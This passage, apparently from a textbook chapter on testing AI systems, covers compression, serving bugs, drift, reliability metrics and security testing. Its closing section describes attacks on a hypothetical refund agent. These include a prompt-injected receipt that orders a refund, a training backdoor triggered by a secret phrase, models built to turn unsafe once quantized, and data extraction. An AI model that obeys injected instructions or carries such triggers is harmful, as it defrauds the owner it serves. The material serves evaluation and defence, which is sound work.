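Rounding is unlikely to have improved the smallest Llama model, so the quality measure is probably crude. GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to decide how to round, produced seven of the ten bad versions. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points. Kaya found no shift with it, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression weakened refusal in some cases and strengthened it in others. Both experiments used only small models, and the large models behind commercial services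 may react differently.

Compression can also undo security work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites evidence that some vulnerabilities appear only after conversion to 4 bits, and that compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. The information probably returns because training a model to forget changes its weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. An attacker can also build a model that behaves safely until a user compresses it. Methods such as *Q-resafe* (2025) try to restore the safety of compressed models, but the repaired models also need testing.

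### Serving

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

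The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A deployed model can answer the same request differently depending on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. Servers process requests in batches, and their software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. A common explanation for this variation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same results.

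Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar fix for another serving program. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode produced one.

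These differences should hardly affect the refund agent's average accuracy, since some cases will flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. They matter more for rules that allow no exceptions. A model that submits a $350 refund for approval once may not do so every time. A developer who measures accuracy on a quiet server, and then runs a load test without grading the answers, never checks the answers customers get when the server is busy.

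### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Faults in serving software can lower quality much more than rounding does. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| What broke | Effect | Dates |
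|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September |
| Server settings | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | From 25 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

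The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of these requests. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

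Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups before releasing them widely. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

The size of the effect also made detection harder. If 0.8% of the refund agent's requests went to the wrong server and every one of them failed, its success rate would fall from 92% to 91.3%. A test with 500 cases has a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points and could not detect that drop. A fault affecting 16% of requests could be obvious, but only in a test that ran at the right time and used the same routing as customers. Anthropic's remedies included making its evaluations more sensitive and running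 them continuously on the systems its customers use.

With open models, the buyer also has to consider who runs the model, because many companies host the same weights with their own software and compression. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial Llama services with those of Meta's released weights, and their statistical test detected a difference in 11. The services have probably changed since, and a different output is not necessarily a worse one, but a buyer can't assume that test results from one host apply to another.

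### The interface

A chatbot's website and its developer interface, or API, can behave differently even when they use the same model. The company may give the website default instructions, web search and safety filters that developers have to set up for themselves.

This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) tested seven chatbots and AI search tools and reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

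McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of the research through the API. The testers said they had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

That reply is hard to assess without knowing how many answers they compared. To establish that an error rate of one in three is the same on both interfaces to within 5 percentage points, they would need about 680 answers from each. Anthropic's objection is plausible, because Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that the company said in 2024 that its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and, it hoped, the API later. But Anthropic said only that the safeguards "may" have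 been inactive, which doesn't show that they would have corrected the errors.

Web search could matter as much as any safeguard. Anthropic says on its election safeguards page that Claude doesn't automatically know about recent developments but can look them up when search is enabled. The company used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to test whether Claude searched. The outside testers counted citations in the chatbots' answers, so search was presumably on for many of them.

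According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic had also recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. A test from before the update might not describe what voters saw afterwards.

A test result therefore applies to a configuration: a model together with its software, instructions, tools and date. For most voters, the relevant configuration is the website. The refund agent's owner should care more about the API, because the agent uses it and would not get safeguards that exist only on the website. The agent's own configuration might change like this between test and use:

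| Part of the configuration | During the 500-case test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit | 4-bit |
| Server | One request at a time | Batches that vary with traffic |
| Instructions | The developer's draft | The draft plus additions from the legal department |
| Tools | A copy of the order database | The live database, which is sometimes slow |
| Returns policy | March | December |

### Changes after release

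A system can also become less accurate even if nobody modifies it, because its users and surroundings change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes several kinds of drift, including data drift, which is a change in the inputs. Suppose the refund agent still succeeds on 95% of English requests and 80% of Spanish ones, but the share in Spanish rises from 20% to 50%. Its overall success rate falls from 92% to 87.5%.

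Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the input and the right answer. If the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a message that used to justify a refund no longer does, though its wording is the same. Label drift is a change in how common each output is, such as when a faulty product makes many more refunds appropriate.

Suppliers and other departments can also change a system. A supplier may update the model without changing its name, or the database team may switch from day-first to month-first dates, so that the agent reads 3 December, now written 12/03, as 12 March. The developer's copy of the model would look the same in either case.

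#### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases to find results that have become worse. Developers usually run one after each change of their own, but they also need to run it on a schedule to catch other people's changes. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months. Keeping the questions fixed allowed clean comparisons, but meant that they could not be adapted to new events. Similarly, the refund agent's test would reward wrong decisions after the return period changes, because its answer key would be out of date.

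Since some answers change by chance, the developer should first run the unchanged version twice. If 10 of the 500 results differ between those runs, 12 differences after an update are no cause for alarm. Kaya used the 8-bit copies in much the same way, to measure how many verdicts change when the overall rate stays the same.

In a staged release, the developer sends a small share of real traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one before increasing that share. At 1% of the refund agent's traffic, the new version would handle 1,000 requests a month. The margin of error on its failure rate after a month would be about 1.7 points, so it would take most of a month to notice a rise from 8% to 10%. At 10% of traffic, it would take about three days. Roughly the same number of customers would have used the new version by then, but a serious fault would reach ten times as many each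 day.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring continues these checks for as long as the system is in use. Lewis and colleagues treat the monitor as a system component that raises an alert when a measurement such as drift or user feedback passes a set threshold. Yet drift came up only twice among the 128 answers in their survey of what practitioners test.

A monitor can easily record response times, input lengths, error messages and the share of requests that end in a refund, but it usually can't record whether each decision was right. Naveed and colleagues explain that true answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so developers use data drift and label drift as substitutes for accuracy. These substitutes can raise false alarms and miss real errors. An increase in Spanish messages would set off a data drift alert even if the agent handled Spanish perfectly. The shorter return period might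 set off no alert, because customers would send the same messages and the agent would keep making the same decisions, many of them now wrong.

The owner learns of some outcomes late, as when an audit uncovers a fraudulent refund months afterwards, and never learns of some wrongful refusals. The owner can partly make up for this by having staff review a random sample of decisions, including refusals. With 200 reviews a month, the margin of error would be about 3.8 percentage points, small enough to notice a serious decline but not a slight one.

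### The Epic sepsis model

Such a gap can last a long time, as it did with a hospital alert system that predates the current generation of AI. Epic, which supplies medical records software, sold a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, though there was little independent evidence of its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

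The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

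Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced missed cases but increased false alarms, or the reverse. It could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The comparison does not show why the results were worse than Epic's. Differences in the patients, the years and the definition of sepsis could all have contributed.

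The problem would have been hard to find through routine monitoring. Counting alerts and checking that they arrived on time would have revealed nothing wrong. Doctors may not know for days whether a patient has sepsis, and they don't always agree on what counts as sepsis. An alert can also change the outcome it predicts, because early treatment may prevent sepsis and make a correct warning look false. To measure how many cases the model missed, Wong and colleagues had to go through the records to establish which patients had developed sepsis, including those who had triggered no alert.

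## Testing robustness and consistency

Before release, a developer can test a system's robustness by changing its inputs or environment and measuring how many more cases it gets wrong. To test consistency, the developer runs the same case several times under the same conditions and checks whether the result stays the same.

### The drop in correctness

Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by r, the drop in correctness that a specified change causes, so a smaller r means a more robust system. The value of r depends on which change the tester makes. For the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, r was 15 percentage points for altered brightness but 67 for altered contrast. A developer who tested only brightness would have thought these models fairly robust.

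Researchers call changes such as blur, noise and fog natural corruptions, because bad weather, a dirty lens or a weak signal can produce similar ones. A program can add them to labelled pictures, and the existing labels still apply. The strength of the change matters as much as its type. Slight pixelation may not reduce the model's accuracy, but enough of it would make the object unrecognisable even to a person.

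Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. "The refund agent is robust" has none of these. A tester could instead report that "the success rate fell from 92% to 90% when we added typing errors to the 500 test requests." Others can check that claim, at least until the owner changes the model or its instructions.

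### Reworded requests, renamed fields and broken tools

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, divides an agent's robustness according to what changes: engineered attacks, infrastructure failures, the operating environment or the instructions. Attackers look for the most damaging change they can find, which calls for a different kind of test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested the other three. They report a ratio instead of a difference:

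R = min( accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1 )

If the refund agent fell from 92% to 82.8%, R would be 0.90. A weaker agent that fell from 40% to 32% would lose fewer percentage points, but its R would be only 0.80.

To test robustness to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The versions are supposed to keep the original meaning, but this is hard to guarantee. For example, one original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

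To test how agents handle changes in their environment, a program altered the format of the data that tools return and the names of the tools' settings. An airline database might return `flightNumber` instead of `flight_number`, and "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The information is the same, so an agent should do equally well unless it relies on one format, like the refund agent that misread 12/03 after the date format changed.

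For tool faults, a program intercepted each tool call and triggered a fault with a probability of 20%. Most were timeouts, server errors, lost connections or refusals because of too many requests. This sounds like a harsh test, but according to the published pseudocode the intercepting program then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

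0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1% of calls

An agent that makes ten calls would meet such a fault in about 19% of tasks, compared with 89% without the built-in retries. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence than the 20% figure suggests.

Only a tenth of the triggered faults were incomplete, garbled or empty responses, which may be more dangerous than obvious errors. The refund agent could take an empty response from the order database to mean that the customer never ordered anything. Timeouts can also cause harm. If the payment service pays the customer but its confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again after the timeout will pay the customer twice. A tester has to check the payment record as well as whether the agent finished the task.

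### Consistency across repeated runs

Two refund agents with the same average success rate of 92% could behave very differently. One might succeed every time on 92% of tasks and fail every time on the rest, while the other has a 92% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

| Five runs of each task | 92% of tasks always succeed | Every task succeeds 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 92% | 92% |
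| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 92% | 66% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.71 |

The fixed agent is easier to manage because its owner can look at the 40 test cases it fails, work out what they have in common and send similar requests to staff. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern. A customer it wrongly refuses can succeed by asking again, but so can a customer who isn't owed anything. If the agent wrongly approves 8% of requests from customers who aren't owed money, one who sends the same request ten times has a 57% chance of getting the money.

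Developers often deal with erratic models by running them several times and keeping the best result. This works for code they can test before using it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of tool calls, points out that an agent whose actions have side effects can't retry without consequences.

The outcome consistency in the table is Rabanser and colleagues' measure. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

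1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. For p = 0.92, it is 0.84², or about 0.71. The tester calculates the score for each task and averages the results. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the average means little without the agent's accuracy.

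Running each task five times slightly overstates an agent's consistency, because an agent with a 92% success rate on a task will often pass all five runs. The erratic agent would score about 0.76 on average.

Real agents are somewhere between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of its business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It succeeded all 20 times on 241 tasks and never on 106. On the other 160 tasks, nearly a third of the total, the result varied between runs. If the model had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on almost none of them.

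A model's overall score can stay steady across repeated runs even when its scores on individual tasks vary widely, because rises on some tasks can cancel out falls on others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test with five runs per task, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score, which varied by only 0.4 points. It was also the least consistent model on individual tasks, where its score had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra.

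A few runs may also not be enough. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes giving models 30 problems, each with a flaw that made it impossible, so the right response was to reject it. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. Either the model behind the service had changed or the first three runs had understated how much its results vary, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

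### Confidence that tells users when to check

An agent that sometimes fails is much more useful if its owner can tell when to check its work. Calibration measures whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares the two figures in each bin:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × | success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

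Here n_b is the number of cases in the bin and N is the total number of cases. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the same statistic, AUC, that Wong and colleagues calculated for Epic's sepsis alerts, but it compares the agent's successes and failures instead of patients with and without sepsis.

Suppose the refund agent reports 92% confidence on all 500 test cases and gets 460 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the owner find the 40 mistakes. Another version reports 97% confidence on 400 cases and gets 388 of them right, then reports 72% on the other 100 and gets 72 right. It has the same accuracy and is also perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.77. If staff checked only the 100 cases with lower confidence, they would find 28 of the 40 mistakes.

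The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The two versions of the refund agent score 0.926 and 0.936, which are close even though the difference between the versions matters a lot to the owner. The score also rises with accuracy alone, so an agent that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence scores 0.99.

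The researchers asked each agent to rate its own work from 0 to 100 after every task, and used the rating as a confidence figure. They chose this method because companies selling access to leading models don't expose the internal signals that other methods need. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) instead uses disagreement between repeated runs as a sign that an agent is unsure which tool call to make. This requires extra runs and can't detect a mistake the agent makes every time.

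A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

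These models are all near the top of the field, but they differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly rather than abstain. If two of them each had 60% accuracy on 100 questions, the one with a 59% rate would give 24 wrong answers and abstain 16 times, while the one with an 11% rate would give 4 wrong answers and abstain 36 times. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of this fivefold gap but probably not all of it.

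### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined these ideas into a single set of measures. They took the four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show how a system fails as well as how often.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result |
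| | Choice of actions | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy that survives tool faults |
| | Environment | Share that survives changed fields and formats |
| | Prompt | Share that survives reworded instructions |
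| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the worst violation was, in tasks that had one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. The score is not a probability, so 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured this probability, because nobody has yet defined what counts as a failure for an agent or which tasks it will face.

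They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and it passes a task if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

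The final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes corrections to the first preprint that are described in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The old formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. Under the new formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The team also added four newer models and stopped agents from looking up GAIA's answers, which they could previously find in an accessible file and on public websites.

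### What improved over 24 months

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't really comparable, because a weak agent can score well on reliability by failing consistently and tolerating mild faults. Comparing successive models is more convincing. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

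τ-bench showed more progress. The table compares two OpenAI models, using the results in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
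| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

With only 26 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 13 points either way, so small differences in this table could easily be due to chance.

Across all the models, outcome consistency improved little. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The way consistency is measured may also explain some of these results. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% right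 and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that got 79.2% right. An agent whose accuracy rises from 13% to 50% will tend to become less consistent, because it starts to solve some tasks only some of the time.

Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA, where models got better at estimating how often they succeed but not at identifying their failures.

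Rewording the instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than tool faults did. On the tracker, agents kept 97% of their accuracy under tool faults and 95% under changed formats, but only 86% under reworded instructions. Scores for rewording varied widely between models, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. A τ-bench agent has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas a GAIA agent may search for the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents cope with broken tools better than with casual phrasing. The result would be less surprising if the built-in retries kept most faults from reaching the agents.

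The newest models generally broke fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 had a combined safety score of 0.96 but broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks. At that rate, the refund agent would break a rule in 6,400 requests a month.

### Whether better models will be reliable anyway

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy today because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use. An obvious objection is that reliability will come with capability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and, if it reports full confidence, perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which no agent is close to on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. It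 doesn't follow that the gap between capability and reliability will last.

The tracker only covers models up to the first half of 2026, and later tests give the objection some support. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares model generations on tasks they can solve, and finds that newer models repeat their successes more often on every benchmark except the medical benchmark HealthBench. In *APIFlow-Bench*, requiring five successes in a row instead of taking the average lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 points, but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26.3 points.

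Other tests still show wide gaps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers engineering simulations, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) covers multi-stage analytical tasks. The figures below for *DMAIC-Bench* come from one group of 48 tasks.

| Test | Model | Runs | At least one success | Every run a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DMAIC-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 47.9% | 29.2% |
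| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |

The gap between tasks completed at least once and tasks completed every time widens with more runs, so the rows are comparable only within a test. Kimi K3 completed more of the business tasks at least once than Opus 5 did, but far fewer every time. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by tasks completed in all 20 runs. Similarly, in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did (47 versus 36), but earned it in all five runs on fewer (9 versus 15).

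Accuracy predicts consistency fairly well. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, the rankings by single-attempt success and by success in all five attempts had a correlation of 0.90. However, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one. Stronger models are usually more consistent, but they remain far from dependable on hard tasks, and the most accurate model isn't always the most consistent. These tests repeated the same tasks unchanged, so they don't change the findings on reworded instructions or confidence.

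Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight the measures or leave some out. The refund agent's owner would want the same decision every time but might not care whether the agent looks up the order before or after the returns policy. An owner who has to explain decisions to an auditor might care about both. This is reasonable, but it makes a single overall score less useful.

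The researchers concede that two benchmarks, each with one harness, cover only a small part of what agents do. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, so an owner could infer little from either score about a third kind of task.

They also concede that a language model, GPT-4o, judged safety. It read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and rated the severity of the errors. The scoring was lenient, because an error that GPT-4o rated "high", such as exposing personal data, usually received only half the maximum weight. The team plans to have people validate the safety measures. The refund agent's owner doesn't need a judge to detect the most common violation, a wrong charge or refund, because a short program can compare the amount paid with the amount owed.

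## Testing security against attackers

A security test looks for the worst result that someone can cause on purpose, whereas an accuracy test averages over typical inputs. A person trying to cheat the refund agent needs only one message that works, and can try again after each failure. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

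1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the owner would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%. A tester would need about 6,000 attempts without a single success to be confident of such a low rate, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the tester had tried.

### Threat models

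A threat model for the refund agent might describe a fraudster who wants money for goods they have kept. The fraudster knows that a language model reads the messages but hasn't seen its instructions. They can write messages, attach files and open several accounts, but they can't alter the harness or the training data. The threat model should also state how many attempts they get. If the owner blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, the 1% attack has only an 18% chance of succeeding from each account.

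Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's probabilities or just its final answer. The fraudster sees only the refund agent's replies, but could download the underlying model and practise with white-box access if its weights are public.

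Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. This is deliberately pessimistic, since an owner can't count on a design staying secret. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips could defeat it in a day.

Besides sending inputs that exhaust a server's resources, an attacker has four main options.

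| Attack | What the attacker does | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Changes an input slightly to cause a wrong output | A doctored photo makes an intact lamp look broken to the model |
| Poisoning | Plants examples in the training data | The model learns to approve any request that contains a certain phrase |
| Extraction | Sends queries to copy the model or recover its training data | The agent reveals an address from an old customer message |
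| Prompt injection | Puts instructions in text that the model will read | An attached receipt tells the agent to issue a refund |

### Altered inputs

Researchers call an input that someone has altered to fool a model an adversarial example. The usual requirement is local adversarial robustness. A model h is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ

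The distance ‖x − x′‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel. The robustness measure r, described earlier, is the average loss of correctness from one specified change. Local robustness requires that no change within the limit alters the output, whether or not the original output is right.

Suppose the refund agent uses a simple model to decide whether a photo shows damage. The photo has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports damage if the total is above zero. A photo of an intact lamp scores −0.4.

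An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which nobody would notice. If they brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the others, each pixel adds 0.0001 to the score. Together the pixels raise the score by 1.0, to 0.6, so the model reports damage. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01 because most changes would cancel out, so a robustness test with random noise would not reveal this weakness.

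The model is locally robust at this photo only up to a δ of 0.4 / (10,000 × 0.01), or 0.004, which is about one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

#### Formal verification

For a model this simple, the calculation is a proof that covers every possible change within the limit. Formal verification is the attempt to prove the same for a neural network, which is much harder because each unit may switch on or off as the input changes. Thirty units that could be on or off give more than a billion combinations to consider. Faster methods calculate a range that must contain the output, but the range is often too wide to prove anything. Exact proofs are therefore practical mainly for small networks and small changes.

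A verifier needs a precise description of the inputs it should cover, which is hard to write for a language model. "All messages that try to trick the agent" is too vague, and faster computers won't solve this problem. Defining the inputs by their distance from a known message doesn't help either, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding a paragraph may change nothing.

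### Poisoned data and extraction

A held-out test set is unlikely to reveal a poisoned model. If the model approves every request that contains a secret phrase, and no test case contains the phrase, its accuracy will look normal. Testers can study the risk by adding a few examples with an invented phrase to the training data, training a copy of the model on it and measuring how often the phrase changes the copy's decisions. They can repeat this with fewer examples to find out how many an attacker would need, and whether the developer's data checks would catch them.

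A developer can test for extraction of training data by planting unique random strings in the data and then seeing whether anyone can get the trained model to reproduce them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified similarly prompted models to recite bug fixes they had seen in training. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out only whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. An attacker can also copy a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. A tester can do the same and count the queries needed before the two models usually agree.

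Defences against these attacks have a poor record. Poisoning and membership inference are among the fields in which later attacks broke published defences, according to Nasr and colleagues.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection to this design, which gives the model no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can write to the model themselves (direct injection) or leave an instruction in an email, web page or file that the model will read later (indirect injection).

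Indirect injection worries security engineers more because the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal data without the user doing anything. An attacker can also send one malicious email to thousands of inboxes and affect every agent that summarises them.

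### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

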